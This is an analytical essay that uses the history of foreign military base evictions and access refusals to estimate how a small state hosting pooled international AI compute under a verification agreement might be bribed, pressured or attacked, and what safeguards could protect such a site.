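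Niger's new rulers ended the country's military agreement with the United States in March 2024, according to ABC News' *US hands over the last military base in Niger*. The two governments then agreed on an orderly departure. U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. Withdrawal from Niger completed* dates the start of the withdrawal to 19 May. The Americans left their base in the capital on 7 July and the one near Agadez on 5 August, well before the agreed deadline of 15 September.

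France withdrew troops or handed over bases in six African countries between August 2022 and July 2025. Its troops left Mali in August 2022, Burkina Faso in February 2023 and Niger in December 2023, each time after a falling-out with a military government. Chad unexpectedly ended its defence agreement with France in November 2024, and the last French soldiers left by the end of January 2025. France handed over its base in Ivory Coast that February and its last one in Senegal in July.

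The first four cases are clearly evictions under Pettyjohn and Kavanagh's rule, which excludes purely voluntary closures. The other two are arguable because France was already planning to shrink its presence in both countries, though Senegal's new president had said publicly that foreign bases were incompatible with sovereignty.

France's four evictions in two and a half years were a very high rate for a country with so few hosts. No average from the American data would have predicted them, because evictions are not independent of each other. Mali's soldiers showed their neighbours that a government could expel the French and survive, and anger at the former colonial power was common across the region. American evictions also clustered, with five between 1975 and 1979. Bases in several similar countries therefore give a user state less insurance against losing access than they seem to.

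### Refusals in the war with Iran

The American war with Iran is the best test of the crisis figures since 2014. On 30 March 2026 Spain closed its airspace to US aircraft taking part in the war (El Día, *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU*, 2026). It also refused the use of Rota and Morón, the two Spanish bases that host American forces. In June its defence minister, Margarita Robles, said Spain would never support military action without backing in international law (ABC Color, *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval*, 2026).

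Pettyjohn and Kavanagh classified Spain as an enduring partner from 1988 onward. Spain had denied or restricted American requests six times, all before 1991, and they thought those problems had faded as its democracy matured. Britain, another enduring partner, refused to let the Americans attack Iran from Diego Garcia. The refusals by Spain and Britain do not overturn a 97% approval rate, but that rate comes almost entirely from the two decades after the Cold War. It may partly reflect the wide international support for several wars of that period.

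The United States was still complaining about Spain's defence spending in July. Libertad Digital's *EEUU sigue "decepcionado" con España por el gasto en Defensa* (2026) reports that Washington was considering giving priority in military contracts and political access to the allies that increased their defence spending most. A refusal can therefore hurt the host state even when the bases stay open.

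Sometimes it is unclear whether a host refused access. In June, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that 500 American aircraft had used Italian bases for the Iran campaign. Italy denied it, according to Público's *Italia niega que EEUU haya usado sus bases para la guerra* (2026). Governments and alliances both have reasons to misrepresent wartime access, so whether a researcher records an approval in this case depends on whether they rely on Rutte or the Italian government.

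### Small hosts and rival money

Five of the 17 evictions were by hosts with fewer than ten million people at the time (Saudi Arabia in 1962, Libya, Barbados, Panama and Kyrgyzstan), and only Barbados had fewer than a million. Nine of the 91 entries in the wider list of challenges are from places with fewer than a million people (Antigua, the Bahamas, Bahrain, Barbados, Greenland and Iceland), and eight of those nine were disputes over terms.

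This might mean that tiny hosts rarely dare to evict a superpower, or only that few of them had American bases to begin with. We can't tell which without a full list of very small hosts and how long each kept its base. The African evictions don't help answer the question, because Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Chad each have well over ten million people.

A rival's money or weapons played a part in two or three of the 17 American evictions. Money was clearly a factor only at Manas. Ethiopia closed the remaining US facilities in 1977 as it was turning to the Soviet Union for arms. Pakistan is a possible third case, since it refused to renew an American listening post near Peshawar in 1968, shortly before it obtained Soviet weapons.

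Ecuador reversed the usual order by looking for a new tenant itself, and there is no sign that China had paid it to remove the old one. The United States paid no rent for Manta and refused to give President Correa the better terms he wanted. According to Draeger, Correa then offered the site to Chinese business interests from the date the lease expired, though Draeger thinks domestic opposition and suspicion of American meddling mattered more.

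In the Sahel, Russia sold its services to host governments. Mali hired the Russian mercenary group Wagner in 2021, at a cost that American officials put at about $10 million a month. Russian military trainers arrived in Niger in April 2024, while the Americans were still there. These governments wanted fighters who would protect them without criticising their coups, so Russia could help replace France and the United States without outbidding either of them.

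Rival states have also used propaganda to press hosts to withdraw access. In the 1960s Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, publicly urged Libya to close Wheelus, an American air base. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 he falsely claimed that American jets there were helping Israel, which set off riots in Tripoli. King Idris survived that crisis, but Gaddafi overthrew him two years later and expelled the Americans.

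This count would not include secret payments or offers that a host used to raise its rent and then turned down. Money from rival powers has probably affected the price of access more often than it has ended access. Most hosts that evicted US forces didn't need to be paid to do so, because they had a new government, an expiring agreement or an angry public.

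## What the base record implies for a small host of pooled AI compute

A country that hosted other powers' AI chips could keep them or hand them to the highest bidder, whereas one that closes a foreign air base keeps only the runway because the aircraft fly home. No country runs a pooled compute site yet, so forecasts of how a host would behave are inferences from bases, ports and the data centres that companies have already built abroad.

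### Where the proposals would put the chips

One detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Under this draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be housed in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the draft's unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

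The draft keeps each country's chips on its own territory. It mentions a third country only in the notes on withdrawal, which list several options. One is for parties to move important AI infrastructure to a country where others could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. The one-sentence note does not specify who would confiscate the infrastructure or what would stop the owner from paying the host to prevent it.

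*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a neutral data centre that a third country or an international institution would control. The state proving its compliance and the state checking it would both guard the doors, so that nothing went in or out unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the site's memory without the other's consent if it feared a raid.

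This neutral site would mainly be used to check what happens in other data centres, but Harack and colleagues also consider much larger sites that would train and run AI models. A state that had put some of its chips in a neutral country would lose them if it broke the agreement, which makes its promise easier to believe. Rivals could add chips gradually and in step as they came to trust the arrangement.

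Harack and colleagues accept that the host could always seize the site by force. It could also restrict which people and equipment reached the building, and monitor the signals coming out. Yet in a footnote they say they see no reason to think the site would give its host much diplomatic or military power, beyond the risk to the data inside. That is plausible for a small facility that only runs checks, but much less so for a site holding a large share of several countries' chips. The base record gives no reason to expect a host to ignore leverage of that size.

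Other work on verification deals mostly with catching cheating by the chips' owners. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six independent ways to detect cheating, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers. They also call for small "trusted clusters" that rival states could physically secure together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might learn secrets. Detection matters less when a host changes sides openly, since everyone would know within hours. The proposals contain little about how much it would cost to buy such a host, or who would defend it from threats.

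### How a compute site differs from a base

If Kyrgyzstan had gone through with closing Manas in 2009, Russia would only have got the Americans to leave, and the tankers would have moved to another airfield. But someone who bought off the host of a compute site could get the chips themselves. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while others, such as Cerebras's WSE-3, are much harder to steal.

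The sale would also be harder to undo. Kyrgyzstan took Russia's money, announced the closure and then sold the Americans five more years. A compute host couldn't reverse the sale after the chips had left the country or the bidder had used them to train a model. The bidder could therefore pay on delivery and would have less need to trust the host, but the owners would lose the chance to make a better offer.

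A compute site would probably have weaker protection than a base. Camp Lemonnier in Djibouti has about 4,000 American personnel, while a data centre might have a few hundred technicians, guards and inspectors. The Doraleh container terminal, which Djibouti seized and kept, may therefore be a better precedent than the nearby foreign bases, all of which Djibouti left alone.

But a port terminal earns money for decades, while Scher and colleagues put the working life of chips at a few years. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines needed to print them. A host that seized a site would struggle to replace its chips unless its new patron could supply them. Without replacements, the site's hardware could be outdated within about five years.

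The chips also need electricity, spare parts, software updates and people who know how to run them. A one-gigawatt site uses several times as much power as a typical $3 billion economy, so a small poor host would need new power stations, and probably imported fuel, just for the chips. Outsiders could cut off any of these supplies. Russia did something similar at Manas, where its refineries provided most of the jet fuel. These dependencies make a seized site hard to keep running for years, but they would be less of an obstacle to a bidder that brought its own engineers and wanted the machines for six weeks.

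Location matters less for chips than for aircraft. Djibouti can charge a lot because few other places are beside the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, but a pooled site could go almost anywhere with enough power, good cables and a government that both sides accept. A small country would therefore have little bargaining power before construction and a great deal afterwards. These are the usual conditions for hold-up, in which a host demands better terms once the investment has been made. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, warns investors that a host state may change its tax, energy or security rules once they can no longer move a data centre. The firm has a commercial interest in giving such warnings, but mining companies and air forces have faced the same risk for decades.

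Hold-up is somewhat less dangerous for a compute site than for an air base because chips are short-lived. An air force builds a runway once, but the owners of a compute site have to decide every few years whether to send new chips. A host that raised its fees too far would get no replacements, though it might still gain by breaking the deal once, just after a large shipment arrived.

### The size of a bid

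According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site under construction in Abu Dhabi, costs $30 billion. Suppose a great power offered the host of a similar site 5% of the site's cost. The table compares that offer with a $3 billion economy whose government takes in 21% of GDP. Djibouti's economy was a little larger in 2020, and its government took in the same share.

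| Site | Cost | Offer of 5% | Share of host's GDP | Years of government revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 megawatts | $3 billion | $150 million | 5% | 0.2 |
| 1 gigawatt | $30 billion | $1.5 billion | 50% | 2.4 |
| 1.33 gigawatts | $40 billion | $2 billion | 67% | 3.2 |

Russia's 2009 package for Kyrgyzstan was also nominally worth about two years of the state budget, but the part that amounted to a gift was about 30% of one year's budget. A cash offer of $1.5 billion to the host in the table would be about eight times as large as that gift, relative to each country's budget.

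The 5% is an illustration and may be low. If the bidder could get $13 billion worth of chips, the bargaining model's equal split would give the host $6.5 billion, more than twice its annual GDP.

A bribe of that size would still matter less to the bidder than the other consequences of taking the chips. Taking them would break an agreement with at least one other great power, which could respond by imposing sanctions, racing to train its own AI or attacking. Past base disputes are a poor guide to that response, because losing an airfield rarely threatened a great power's survival. If the risk of that response doesn't deter the bidder, the price of bribing a small host probably won't either.

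### What the bidder would be buying

The chips are the most valuable part of the site. An H100 draws 700 watts. If servers, networking and cooling double that, a gigawatt can run about 700,000 of them. At the 2025 price they would cost $22 billion, which is roughly consistent with $30 billion for the whole site. If they lose their value evenly over five years, they would be worth $13 billion after two. A country that can buy chips freely has little reason to steal old ones, so the most likely buyer is a state that is short of chips because of export controls or the agreement itself.

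A bidder might instead want to use the site for a few months. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Scaled up to a gigawatt, that is about $5 billion for a year. Spreading the $30 billion cost over five years gives a similar figure of $6 billion a year. A year's delay isn't quite the same as a lost year of use, but by either method six months at the site would be worth about $2.5 billion to $3 billion on the commercial market.

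The military or political value could be much higher, and the bidder might not need six months. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in under three hours, so 700,000 would take about 24 minutes. Even a run 500 times larger would take just over eight days if all the chips could work on it together.

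That last condition gives the owners some protection. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If the owners wired the site with slow cables, a bidder would have to rewire it before training anything large, which would give the other parties more time to react. The delay would be shorter if the bidder brought the equipment.

The easiest thing for a host to sell would be the departure of the inspectors, which it could bring about without touching the chips. It could refuse visas, claim to have found a safety problem or start a dispute over diplomatic immunity, and present each step as a matter of sovereignty. Brookings points out that a host's laws may also let it force companies to disclose data or change how they operate. Hosts of American bases restricted access far more often than they ended it, so gradual restrictions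 on inspectors seem likelier than a sudden seizure of the chips.

An expulsion is hard to price. It gives the bidder a period in which nobody can see how the chips are used, but by itself it provides no computing power. That period could be worth almost as much as buying the use of the site if the bidder already runs part of it, but it is worth very little if the other parties would switch the chips off the same day.

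Some bidders might pay just to have the site shut. A power that was losing the AI race, or had stayed outside the agreement, could gain from cutting off everyone else's computing. Such an offer is the closest parallel to Russia's in 2009. It would also be the easiest for the host to carry out, since a government can turn off the electricity without knowing anything about chips.

The owners have more than $20 billion of equipment inside the building, so they should be willing to beat a bid of $1.5 billion if they hear about it in time. A host could therefore make money by advertising a rival's interest, as Bakiyev's officials did in Bishkek, without intending to sell. That would be expensive for the owners but much safer than a secret sale.

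### The Gulf's AI campuses

The United Arab Emirates shows how a compute host bargains with a great power today, although it is rich and has already taken a side. Its planned campus in Abu Dhabi would use five gigawatts, with Stargate UAE as the first phase. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the president's brother, leads the project with partners including Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

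Under those terms, the United States gives the UAE access to technology instead of cash in return for exclusion. Washington could get them because it controls what the UAE wants most, and because the UAE will need to ask again when the next generation of chips comes out. A state that hosts a foreign air base needs nothing comparable from the country using it.

The chips also come with supervision. According to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, the United States expanded its export controls on chips in 2023 and later began a programme that approves data centre operators in advance if they meet strict rules. G42 has set up a "Regulated Technology Environment" for its American technology. At KAUST, a Saudi university, an outside security consultant approved by the US Commerce Department oversees a supercomputer. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) argues for making such oversight a standard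 part of chip deals, but it discloses that the KAUST consultant is the firm's own security business, which stands to gain work if that happens.

These arrangements show that a host will accept foreign monitoring of computers on its soil if the reward is large enough. They are a poor model for a neutral site because one power chooses the monitor and supplies the chips. China would have good reason to doubt a host that depended on Washington for every upgrade. Using both an American and a Chinese supplier might solve that problem, though each country would then worry about the other's hardware.

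Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies already rent space in the same data centres around the world, where a tenant could tamper with a competitor's machines or plant a spying device near them. The American and Chinese bases in Djibouti are at least a few miles apart, but a pooled site would deliberately put the rivals' most sensitive equipment under one roof. Joint control of the doors would do little about a device already inside.

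#### Damage in the war with Iran

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes cut the power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). A few cheap drones can evidently disable a data centre for a large part of its chips' working life.

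Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) also blames the United States for giving commercial data centres a military use. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war.

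If Iran targeted the data centres because they did military work, a civilian site far from any base would be safer. A site that held both American and Chinese chips might be safer still, since attacking it would anger two great powers, though this argument is untested, as is the same argument about Djibouti's mix of foreign bases. Iran may also have wanted to hurt the Gulf economies, in which case any expensive building could have been a target.

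The agreement could itself make the host a target. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows any party to take "Protective Actions", up to seizing or bombing chips, if it has credible evidence that somebody is using them to develop superintelligence. The threat of an air strike should discourage a host from accepting a bribe. But a small country could also be bombed over a false alarm, and a sensible government would want to be paid for that risk.

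The UAE has revised its plans in response to the attacks. The Straits Times reports that the later phases will probably be spread around the country instead of filling one campus of ten square miles. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and even sites inside mountains. Spreading out or burying chips helps protect them from missiles but can make them harder to govern. Under the draft treaty, parties are not to scatter chips among so many places that inspectors can't monitor them all, and the threat to destroy a site used for cheating is weaker if the site is under a mountain.

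Companies haven't abandoned the region. OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by September, according to MSN, but another American company, Together AI, has arranged to use 250 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, Gizmodo reported. Cheap, quickly available power seems to outweigh the danger for some tenants. Governments should give that danger more weight when deciding where to put chips that an entire agreement depends on. As Brookings notes, no deal with a host can guarantee that a site is physically safe.

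### Several sites and shared keys

Harack and colleagues, in the same footnote where they play down the host's power, suggest building several neutral sites in different countries so that no single host can win concessions by threatening a shutdown. If five hosts each had 200 megawatts, instead of one having a gigawatt, a bidder that bought one host would get a fifth of the chips. The eight-day training run would then take about 41 days.

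But each host would be cheaper to buy. An offer of 5% would be $300 million, still 10% of GDP in a $3 billion economy. If each host had an independent 10% chance of accepting an offer, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000, but the chance of losing at least one would be 41%. Using several sites therefore works only if the agreement can survive the loss of one. The chances also wouldn't be independent, just as France's evictions from the Sahel weren't.

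Requiring joint consent could make the chips useless to a host acting alone. For example, the chips could need a licence to keep running, which several parties would have to renew together. A host that expelled the inspectors could then use the chips only until the current licence ran out. With monthly licences, that would be about two weeks on average, still long enough for the eight-day run. Weekly licences would usually stop the run before it finished.

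If the voting rule requires every party to agree, each one can shut the site down, and Harack and colleagues point out that destroying any single key would end all future licences. If a majority is enough, the site is more robust, but a great power might buy the majority as well as the host, and four small states with a vote each could cost less than one site.

The draft treaty has a related weakness. It lets its Executive Council disable chips remotely if nobody can verify what the chips are being used for. But the council at first consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so if one of them had bought the host's cooperation, it could veto the shutdown. Scher and colleagues mention the option of letting each country switch off the chips on its own. This avoids the veto, but it also lets either country end the arrangement on impulse. That seems the better risk for a site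 on neutral ground, because an unnecessary shutdown is easier to recover from than a secret training run.

### Chips that stop working

Remote disabling reduces what a bidder would pay. If a bidder thinks there is a 90% chance that the locks will hold, $13 billion worth of chips is worth only $1.3 billion to it, less than the $1.5 billion bribe. No base agreement has had a comparable safeguard. The Americans could fly their tankers out of Manas, but they had to leave the runway behind.

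The locks have to withstand a state that holds the chips and has good engineers and plenty of time. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that controls robust enough to withstand competent states would take another two to five years to develop. Baker and colleagues expected on-chip and attached monitoring to be open to circumvention until research had made substantial progress. Until then, the owners would need something cruder, such as explosive or chemical charges in the racks, or inspectors with the authority to destroy the machines. A host might object to the charges and could arrest the inspectors.

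Disabling the chips also doesn't recover what they have already produced. A bidder could copy the trained models off-site and accept the loss of the hardware. The right to wipe memory helps only if someone uses it within hours.

### Paying the host over time

A host offered a one-off bribe would weigh it against the fees it expects in future, so the owners can outbid the bribe by promising a steady income. At a discount rate of 5%, a fee of $194 million a year for ten years is worth $1.5 billion today. The annual fee would be less than 1% of the site's price, but more than Djibouti earned from all five of its bases.

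The protection shrinks as the payments run out. With five years left, the remaining fees are worth about $840 million, so the same bribe would succeed. The owners could extend the contract every year so that the host always had ten years of income ahead of it. Even then, a president who expected to lose office in two years would count only about $360 million of that income, and less if the fees went to the treasury and the bribe went to a private account. A larger bribe would also require a larger fee. Against an offer of $6.5 billion, the fee would need to be about $840 million a year, more than a quarter of the host's GDP.

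Giving the host computing power might work better than paying it cash. If the owners let the host's hospitals, schools and companies use part of the site, many people there would have a reason to keep it running. The evidence from bases is not very encouraging, since local contracts didn't save Manas or Subic Bay. Access to the chips would reach more of the population than a mess-hall contract, but nobody has tested whether voters would care.

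### Guards and guarantors

Harack and colleagues compare a neutral site to an embassy, which its home country usually defends. A few embassy-style guards could stop a mob or a corrupt general, but not the host's whole army. A larger force from several countries would make seizing the site much riskier, but it would also turn the data centre into a foreign base, with the accidents, trials and protests that such bases bring. It would also put American and Chinese soldiers in one compound during the crisis in which the site mattered most.

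Outside guarantors would cost less. Several states could promise to defend the host or to punish any power that bribed or threatened it. Cyprus is a discouraging precedent, since its guarantors had aims of their own. A guarantee of the compute site would face a similar problem, because the states strong enough to give one are also the most likely bidders. Middle powers that own chips at the site might be more dependable because they would have something to lose. They could at least promise in advance to cut off spare parts and engineers.

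### A richer host

The simplest way to make the host hard to buy is to choose one that doesn't need the money. An offer of $1.5 billion is half the GDP of a $3 billion economy, but only 0.3% of GDP in a $500 billion economy, roughly the size of the UAE's. A bidder would have to pay the larger host $250 billion to match the effect, several times what the site cost. A rich host could also supply the power and skilled staff. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the UAE alongside the United States at the top of its list of countries for building data centres, mainly because projects there get power quickly.

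National wealth doesn't protect against bribes to individuals. Ministers in rich countries have taken bribes, and a bidder that needs the inspectors removed for two weeks may need to bribe only the interior minister. A wealthy host might also want to use the chips itself, which would be harder for a poor host without engineers.

Wealth doesn't remove the danger of threats either. The UAE gave up its AI ties with China to get American chips, and its oil money couldn't stop Iranian drones. American bombers left Fairford in Britain after a reported Iranian threat, even though Britain has nuclear weapons and a far larger economy than the UAE. A rich host is expensive to bribe, but to resist a great power it needs allies, air defences or the ability to do without that power's goods. A small rich country may have none of these, and if it joins an alliance to get them, it is no longer neutral.

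A host's motive may matter more than the income it receives. Among countries that hosted American bases, those that took them mainly for money evicted the troops far more often than those that valued the relationship with the United States. If the analogy holds, the best host would be a country that fears uncontrolled AI and wants the agreement to succeed. A government that merely offered the lowest fee would be a worse choice, even if its chips had better locks.
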